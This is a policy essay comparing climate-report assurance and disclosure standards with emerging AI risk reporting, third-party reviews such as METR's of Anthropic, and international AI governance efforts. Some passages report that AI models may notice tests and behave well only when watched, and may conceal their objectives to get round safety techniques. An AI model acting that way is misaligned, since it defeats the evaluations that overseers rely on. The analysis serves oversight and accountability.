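Suppose a drinks company with 40 factories reports its Scope 1 emissions. For limited assurance, the assurer mostly asks staff how they collected the figures, checks the method and compares the total with last year's. For reasonable assurance, the assurer also tests the company's internal controls and traces a sample of figures back to fuel invoices and meter readings. If one factory typed 500 tonnes instead of 5,000, either check would probably catch the sudden drop. If another factory left out the same boiler every year, the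 total would show no unusual change, and probably only the invoices would reveal the mistake.

The two opinions are also worded differently. After a limited engagement, the assurer writes that nothing has come to light to suggest the report is materially wrong, and after a reasonable one, that the report is right in all material respects. Limited work can range from little more than a careful reading to something close to an audit, so the assurer has to summarise what it did. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) give model opinions for both levels but describe that summary only in general terms, because the work differs between companies.

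The IAASB issued ISSA 5000, its standard for checking sustainability reports, in November 2024. It applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to the board's *Frequently Asked Questions Sustainability Assurance* (2025). A company whose financial year starts in January will therefore have its 2027 report checked under the standard in 2028. Assurers could already use a general standard and one for greenhouse gas figures.

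The IAASB explains that ISSA 5000 works with any suitable reporting standard and that professionals other than accountants can use it. The IAASB and IESBA's *Global Baseline Standards Sustainability Assurance* (2025) describes ethics rules for assurers as part of the same package.

The EU's 2022 reporting law required limited assurance from the start and told the European Commission to adopt standards for reasonable assurance by October 2028 if it found the step feasible. The directive of February 2026 dropped the plan for reasonable assurance to keep companies' costs down, so European reports will need only limited assurance. *Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (IAASB staff, 2025) argues that assurers can use ISSA 5000 for European reports. Mexico still plans to require reasonable assurance, so its companies' emissions figures may one day get a more thorough check than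 those of much larger European companies.

### How many companies get their reports checked

Most large companies already pay to have at least some of their sustainability information checked. In IFAC's survey, the share was about seven in ten for 2022. Accounting firms did more than half of this assurance work, and consultancies, engineers and certification companies did much of the rest. Most of the opinions gave only limited assurance.

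"Some" may not be much. Companies often have only their Scope 1 and 2 emissions checked. On CDP's estimate that supply-chain emissions are on average 11.4 times as large, such an opinion would cover about 8% of a typical company's footprint:

1 ÷ (1 + 11.4) ≈ 8%

Assurance seems to improve the data. In 2018 Brian Ballou and colleagues found that companies with assured reports were more likely to correct previously published figures. Such corrections are usually a good sign, since they mean somebody looked for mistakes and found them. But these companies chose to pay for assurance, and they may already have cared more about their data than their competitors did. British fund managers also gave the lack of independent checks as a reason for ignoring voluntary emissions figures, so assurance might make a figure more useful even without changing it.

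### What AI laws require

AI laws use outsiders in several ways, and only one of them resembles an annual audit.

| Arrangement | What the outsider examines | Is it compulsory? | Who chooses the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's SB 315 | Whether a large developer followed its own safety framework | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer |
| EU Code of Practice | The model itself, for each systemic risk | For companies that signed, with exceptions | The developer |
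| Commission's evaluations under the AI Act | Whether the model complies, or what systemic risks it poses | When the Commission decides | The Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Whatever the developer asks it to | No, but the developer must describe any use of outsiders | The developer |

Illinois is the first state to require audits, as the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard, but California and New York do not require audits. Any problems the Illinois audits find may therefore be the only such findings in the country.

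Under the EU Code, a developer should test its model and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. It can skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

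The Commission has been able to evaluate models itself since August 2026. It can do so if the documents it requested don't show whether a developer complies, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Because this doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill, it is the closest thing in AI to a bank inspection. In December the Commission was planning investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could become an early test of this power.

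SB 53 requires much less. A developer must state to what extent outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, and it may report that they took no part. Readers can still notice when a developer stops using outside evaluators. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" if officials are to verify what companies claim.

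### METR's review of Anthropic

The most detailed outside checks so far have been voluntary. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. In its first review, METR (2025) examined an argument that two Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic shared drafts and internal material and answered questions, and both organisations revised their documents several times during the review.

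This kind of checking can catch weak evidence. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, partly based on a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model couldn't do the research.

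Anthropic published its next report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The eight-part argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claims that its models probably aren't very good at acting in secret, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through everything a model does. If a model did have such severe misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

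Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe it as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or black out any part of the review, but did neither. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of its conclusions.

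METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its goals are, but that reassurance weakens as models become more capable. It might last longer if good training or monitoring were keeping the risk low.

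METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one, which makes the report less reassuring. Anthropic itself acknowledges that its models may notice they are being tested more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass, and the company would learn little about its behaviour at other times.

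METR's reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the published report would have rated the monitoring too highly without knowing it. METR could at least tell the public that the missing evidence was unfavourable.

### More access, more redactions

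Before METR published that review, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors have, along with company hardware and office space. It also gave up any veto over their risk analyses, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic itself set its threshold for such research, changed it after its previous report and judged whether it had been crossed.

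The other result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

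In October, METR saw one document and published everything it wrote about it. In November it saw far more, but the public got its conclusions without most of the best evidence. Auditors don't publish a client's invoices either, but auditing standards are public, so readers of an audit opinion know roughly what the auditor had to do before signing it. Readers of METR's assessment have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR stresses that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

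### Where AI reviewers stand compared with accountants

Assurers check a report against a set of criteria. For emissions, they can use the ISSB's standards and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, and two competent firms should reach similar answers. The Illinois auditors will check each developer against the framework it wrote for itself. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards". That may be a sensible start, because nobody yet knows which safety practices work best. It also gives companies a reason to keep their promises, though a company whose promises are weak could still pass.

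Independence is a problem in both fields. Companies pay the accountants who check them, and the profession has long lists of rules to limit this conflict of interest, covering investments, family ties and other work for the same client. AI reviewers have no shared rules of this kind. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges thinks that accountants' rules would probably force METR to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any powers METR has.

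Gyges wrote a month before the new access began, and METR's later reviews partly answer the first charge because they include findings unfavourable to Anthropic. The point about powers still holds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded reviewers to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. A listed company can dismiss its accountants, but it normally has to appoint new ones. If Anthropic ended METR's access, no American law would require it to let anyone else in until the Illinois audits start in 2028.

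Access also determines which mistakes a reviewer can find. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that the filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons had been off in 133 million chats with contractors. The Next Web reported that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Someone reading Anthropic's description of the filters, or testing them on the public product, would have had no reason to suspect this. A reviewer who compared a sample of internal chats with the filters' records might have found it within days, much as an accountant with the fuel invoices would find a boiler missing from a company's emissions report.

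Accountants also face heavier penalties for careless work than AI reviewers do. An auditor who carelessly signs a false opinion can lose a licence, pay a fine and, in many countries, be sued by investors. A non-profit that misses a danger in an AI model mainly risks its reputation. Heavier liability might make AI reviewers more careful, but at this stage it could also drive away the few who are qualified, or lead them to hedge their findings.

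Few people have the skills to check what AI companies report about risk. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR, a small organisation, assessed the risk from AI agents used inside four of the largest developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in the same few weeks. People with these skills also move between research, companies and government. Since working on the Carnegie Endowment's report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports. By contrast, the accounting firms that check climate reports have hundreds of thousands of staff, though many of them are new to the subject.

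### The same tick for different checks

A common report format can make weak checking harder to see. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two imaginary developers, both tick a box marked "independently reviewed" on a standard model report. Alder's reviewer spent a week reading the company's own summary, while Birch's spent three months inside the company and repeated its main tests. A hospital choosing between their models sees no difference from the reports. If each company had written its report in its own way, the hospital would at least have had to read how each review was done.

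When auditors check companies against their own promises, a company that tests less can get a better result than one that tests more. Alder's framework promises one week of outside testing for each model, and Birch's promises six. Alder completes its week, but Birch runs out of time and stops after five. An auditor would pass Alder and fail Birch, although Birch's model had five times as much testing.

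Regulators don't have to wait for a full auditing standard to avoid this. They could require every outside reviewer to answer a few fixed questions next to the verdict:

- What did the reviewer see: the published report, internal documents, or the model and the company's systems?
- Did the reviewer repeat any tests, or only read the results?
- Did the reviewer compare the company with its own promises or with an outside standard?
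- What did the company remove before publication, and did the reviewer's conclusion depend on it?
- Who paid, and could the company have blocked the review?

METR already answers several of these questions at the top of its reviews, so an outsider can tell that its October verdict rested on one document and its November verdicts on much more. The answers would let an insurer or a regulator decide how much weight to give each verdict, though they wouldn't make the verdicts equally reliable. A bank makes a similar judgment when it sees whether an emissions figure has limited or reasonable assurance.

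Labels of this kind can encourage companies to settle for the lighter review. Once "limited" became an acceptable level for sustainability reports, most companies bought only that, and the EU has now given up on requiring more. If AI developers could satisfy the law by having a reviewer read a single document, many would probably do so. For the most capable models, a law could set a minimum, such as letting reviewers see internal records and repeat the main tests, and leave the lighter reviews to smaller developers.

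## Which conditions for convergence does AI have?

Auditors in Illinois, officials in Brussels and reviewers at METR will judge AI developers by different rules. Companies that reported on climate also faced differing rules before 2023, and five conditions seem to have helped those reporting schemes merge. A single merger can't show that all five are necessary, but they are a reasonable way to judge how close AI disclosure is to convergence.

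| Condition | Climate reporting | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Readers with leverage | Large asset managers told boards which schemes to use | Investors are interested but have no common list of questions |
| A short, accepted template | The TCFD's 11 items | A draft with ten items, and ten subjects shared by three state laws |
| A trusted host with a route into law | The IFRS Foundation, with IOSCO's endorsement | Several candidates, each with a gap |
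| Agreed measurement | The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, from 2001 | No common unit or test |
| Legal backing | Came last, country by country | Came first, in the EU and three US states |

### What investors can see

AI companies received 61% of all venture capital in 2025, so investors have plenty of influence over them. But according to *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?* (Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes et al., 2026), investors have no common language, disclosure framework or comparable indicators for judging how well a company manages AI risk. In 2020, BlackRock and State Street could ask boards to use SASB's guidelines because those guidelines already existed, while asset managers today have no equivalent for AI.

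Saeri and colleagues, most of whom work at MIT, measured how much companies tell the public about AI risks without such a scheme. They took the 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model matched passages in these documents to a list of 24 AI risks, and a human reviewer made the final decision on each risk for each company. The researchers invited the companies to submit corrections, and 16 replied.

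Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, but the researchers estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest acknowledged none, with a margin of error from 54% to 70%. The contrast among general-purpose developers is based on only 13 companies, of which 11 (85%) acknowledged discrimination and two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. Companies were no more likely to mention the risks that a group of 272 experts rated most severe than other risks. None of the 100 largest mentioned the danger that AI will concentrate power in the hands of those who control it.

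The study probably understates what developers publish about misalignment, because it left out model cards, where they would be most likely to discuss it. It also left out unlisted developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But most investors read corporate reports rather than model cards, and companies seem to carry little over from one to the other. Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) covers the formal reports of 25 large technology companies and 25 other large companies. Some companies mentioned their model cards but didn't report the findings in them. While 84% warned of legal or regulatory trouble, only 32% discussed how AI might affect jobs. Nearly everything they reported about effects on people was qualitative.

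### Anthropic's warnings to investors

In October 2026, Anthropic published the filing that US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. Its risk section is 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company also says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. The models also write much of Anthropic's code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could weaken the training of later ones.

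The investors' test can therefore lead a company to disclose even extreme risks if a disaster would also ruin the company. But these are warnings about what could happen, and an investor couldn't use them to rank Anthropic against another developer. Companies also have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders may sue over one they left out.

Critics disagree about what AI risk disclosures leave out. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic covers AI's risks to its shareholders but not the risks its products pose to everyone else. Chakravorti keeps a register of 103 AI risks, with cases such as a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on an algorithm. Anthropic's filing mentions overreliance once and never mentions the loss of skills. Chakravorti wants the company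 to file a separate "Public Risk Statement". Several of the cases involve other organisations' systems, so they support a disclosure duty for the whole industry better than one for Anthropic alone.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, instead complains that Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. He says the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats misalignment mostly as a routine engineering problem.

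Anthropic also warns that people may use its public statements about AI risk against it in court. A developer with that worry has a reason to write its safety reports cautiously, whatever format regulators choose.

### A template with ten items

The draft that Partnership on AI published in July 2026 puts AI under the four headings of the climate template.

| Heading | What the company would describe |
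|---|---|
| Governance | 1. How the board oversees AI |
| | 2. What part management plays |
| Strategy | 3. AI's risks and opportunities for the business, and their effects on its finances |
| | 4. The effects of its AI strategy on people, society and the environment |
| | 5. The views of workers, customers and others affected |
| Impact, risk and opportunity management | 6. How it identifies and ranks AI's impacts, risks and opportunities |
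| | 7. What it does about them |
| Metrics and targets | 8. How it checks whether its approach works |
| | 9. The metrics it uses |
| | 10. Its goals and targets |

Companies would put this information in reports they already write. None of the main sustainability standards has a topic on AI, but companies can report on it under all of them. Under the ESRS, a company must write its own disclosure on any material topic the standards don't cover. Under IFRS S1, it can report AI as a separate risk or as part of another topic. SASB's 77 industry standards date from 2018 and don't cover AI, but companies can add matters that SASB didn't list.

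Partnership on AI leaves each company to apply the materiality test in its own reporting rules. A bank whose AI wrongly refused loans would therefore report significant harm to customers under the ESRS, but would report it under IFRS S1 only if the refusals could affect the bank's prospects.

The draft's main weakness is its metrics. It suggests several, such as audit results, safety incidents and the share of revenue from high-risk uses, but defines none of them, so two companies could follow all ten of its items and publish no figure in common. The TCFD's list had the same problem, except that it also included emissions, which companies already knew how to count.

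Saeri and colleagues would be more prescriptive. They propose that all large companies report on a small core of risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. Companies in vulnerable industries would report additional risks, such as fraud for banks. Companies would also report risks that come with their role, such as developing or deploying AI. They would have to link each safeguard to the risk it addresses. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 describe some safeguards but rarely explain which risk a safeguard is for. The researchers argue that version 2.0 of the HAIP questionnaire doesn't fix this, because a company can describe its whole risk process without naming one risk that it faces.

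Their scheme would produce more specific reports, but someone would have to decide which risks belong to which industry. The researchers would start from their experts' ratings, which are informed opinions about events that mostly haven't happened yet. Governments also have less reason to accept either proposal than they had to accept the TCFD's work, which the G20 had asked for. For frontier developers, the closest thing to an accepted template is probably the list of ten subjects in the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but it applies to only a handful of companies and was not written for investors.

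### Who could write the standard

Several bodies could take the part that the IFRS Foundation played for climate.

| Candidate | Mandate | Members | Power to secure adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Advises governments, and runs the HAIP questionnaire | Mostly high-income countries, without China | Its recommendations don't bind governments |
| ISO, the International Organization for Standardization | Writes voluntary technical standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI | National standards bodies from over 160 countries, including the US and China | Customers can demand certificates, and laws can refer to its standards |
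| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Helps government AI institutes share testing methods | Ten founding members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU, but not China | None of its own |
| Frontier Model Forum | Lets large developers share safety practices | Founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Members can adopt a practice at once, and drop it as easily |
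| ISSB | Writes disclosure standards for investors | A board of individual experts | More than 45 jurisdictions use its standards or are moving towards them |

The ISSB has the best route into law, but it writes for investors and expects its board to shrink. In April 2026 it put its new requirements on nature into a practice statement that companies don't have to follow, so it probably wouldn't rush to make AI a compulsory topic.

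ISO has the widest membership. Its AI standard requires a company to list every control in a set catalogue and justify including or leaving out each one. Readers could compare two companies' lists line by line. But a certificate only shows that a company has a system for managing AI, which doesn't establish that its models are safe.

The government institutes know the most about testing models, but the Frontier Model Forum could probably move fastest. However, the Forum's member developers would be writing the questions they had to answer, and rivals or campaigners might not trust the result.

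AI risk disclosure may not need one body to do everything. In climate reporting, two non-profits wrote the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the ISSB required companies to use it, and governments made the ISSB's standards compulsory. For AI, the institutes could design the tests, ISO or the OECD could publish the format, and legislators could refer to it in law.

### The Paris Call and the G20

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which comes close to such a plan. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository for them. They also saw value in classifying incidents in the same way.

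The Dutch government lists nine governments as signatories of the declaration, including the UK, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the totals as six countries and ten companies. The counts may differ partly because the declaration remained open to new signatories, according to *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026).

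CeSIA, the French safety centre that compared the HAIP questionnaire with EU rules, complained that the declaration was too weak. The signatories did not agree on limits to risk, and developers promised to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate". The US, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions.

Britain wants to raise the subject at the G20, which it will chair in 2027. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would seek common global principles and standards for AI, as B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reported. The government has since proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would call for incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

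The TCFD began with a G20 request to the Financial Stability Board, and the G20 could make a similar request about AI. The board's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 ministers in August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). But the board is responsible for the financial system, so its task force would probably start with banks and insurers and do little about biological weapons.

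Agreement is also harder to reach than it was in 2015. The G20 works by consensus, and the White House opposes global governance of AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the US and China. The UN includes both countries, but its Secretary-General, António Guterres, can't compel governments to agree. On 23 November he called on them to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

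### Laws before measurements

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol had been available for 16 years when the TCFD asked companies to report their emissions. With AI, legislators asked for reports before there was a common way to measure risk. Developers still choose their own tests and thresholds, and in November OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly over whether perplexity was a suitable common measure. The Paris signatories want the institutes' network to help make results more comparable, but they set no date.

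One advantage of passing laws early is that California already requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, whereas companies reporting on climate spent years choosing which of the TCFD's recommended disclosures to cover. The drawback is that each legislature has fixed its own wording, so a common standard now has to fit around these differences.

A good international standard could reach AI developers in both the EU and California without a new law. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that follows a European standard approved by the Commission is presumed to comply, and European standards bodies often adopt ISO's texts. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, though a vague description might satisfy the rule.

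Governments disagree about what to do next. Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In the US, several bills before Congress would override the state laws. Saeri and colleagues note that an advisory committee to the SEC called American companies' AI disclosures "uneven and inconsistent" in 2025. But the SEC is scrapping its climate rule on the grounds that the rule exceeded its powers, so it is unlikely to write a similar one for AI.

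### Where the comparison with climate fails

The largest difference may be how much of the harm falls outside the company. Suppose that Alder, the imaginary developer, is worth $200 billion, and that its models have a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs the world $2 trillion. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so the expected costs are:

Everyone: 1% × $2 trillion = $20 billion a year

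Alder's shareholders: 1% × $200 billion = $2 billion a year

Alder would have to tell investors about a risk of this size. But a safeguard that removed the risk for $5 billion a year would be well worth it for the world but a bad investment for Alder. Investors who read the report would have no financial reason to ask for the safeguard unless they owned shares in many of the other companies the disaster would hurt, as large index funds do. Insurers might normally press for safeguards too, but Anthropic warns that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

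Secrecy is another obstacle to convergence. A cement maker has few reasons to hide its emissions from foreign governments, but the results of an AI developer's tests for biological or cyber weapons capabilities could help an enemy. The Paris signatories promised to publish only non-sensitive findings, and each government will decide what is sensitive. The shared format may therefore omit the most dangerous results.

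AI also changes faster than standard-setters usually work. The share of US companies with 250 or more employees that use AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August, according to census figures that Saeri and colleagues cite. By comparison, the ISSB issued its first standards about eight years after the G20 made its request.

Having few frontier developers makes convergence harder in some ways and easier in others. A climate scheme could succeed without any one company, but an AI scheme would be missing a large part of the information if Google or Meta stayed out. Figures are also hard to anonymize. If California removes the names from a summary of three incidents, people in the industry may still guess which companies had them. But a dozen chief executives can meet in one room, and a standard that ten companies adopt could cover most of the field.

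Other differences should also make agreement easier. An outsider can't measure a factory's emissions without its fuel records, but anyone with access to several public models can run the same test on all of them. An AI institute could publish comparable results even if the developers never agreed on a method, though not for models that companies use only internally. Developers may also want rules that bind their rivals. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic won't slow its development alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. A company in that position has more reason to support a common rule than a voluntary one.

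### Should AI risk go into sustainability reports?

Witzel and Bhargava (2023), in *AI-Related Risk*, argue for handling AI through environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting and the ISSB. They argue that company accounts leave out much of what now makes companies valuable. They cite an estimate that intangible assets, such as software and reputation, rose from 17% of the market value of large American companies in 1975 to 84% in 2015. AI affects many of these assets, for better and worse, so investors need to know how companies manage it. Witzel and Bhargava also hope that reporting would make finance directors build systems to monitor AI risk, as they do for other reported information. They consider only risks to the reporting company. Both work with a company that sells AI governance services.

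There is some interest in using sustainability reporting to protect workers. *Aligning Sustainability Disclosure Standards with Trustworthy AI Governance* finds that existing indicators on working conditions, training, and health and safety already match parts of a 2025 pledge on AI at work. It also finds large gaps in coverage of the risks of AI systems themselves.

Reports so far give the idea limited support. *Artificial Intelligence as an Emerging Risk Dimension in Corporate Sustainability Reporting* (2026) examines 20 companies' sustainability reports and finds that they mention AI risks more often, but with little depth or consistency. Few explain how the company governs AI internally or how automated decisions affect people's rights. The article calls for clearer guidance in the standards. It also cites the objection that companies generally have no interest, even in the long run,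 in removing costs that fall on others. Clearer guidance wouldn't answer that objection. Double materiality partly does, because it makes companies disclose such costs, but it doesn't make companies pay them.

The ESG route seems better suited to companies that use AI than to those that build the most capable models. If a bank wrongly refuses loans, its customers can complain, its regulator can fine it, and it can publish figures in its annual report that both investors and customers can use. The people at risk from Alder's models may have no dealings with Alder, and the evidence they need is mostly in test results that an annual report would reduce to a paragraph. Alder could still report its lawsuits and energy use to investors in the same format as the bank, while sending its test results to the AI Office and publishing what it safely can.
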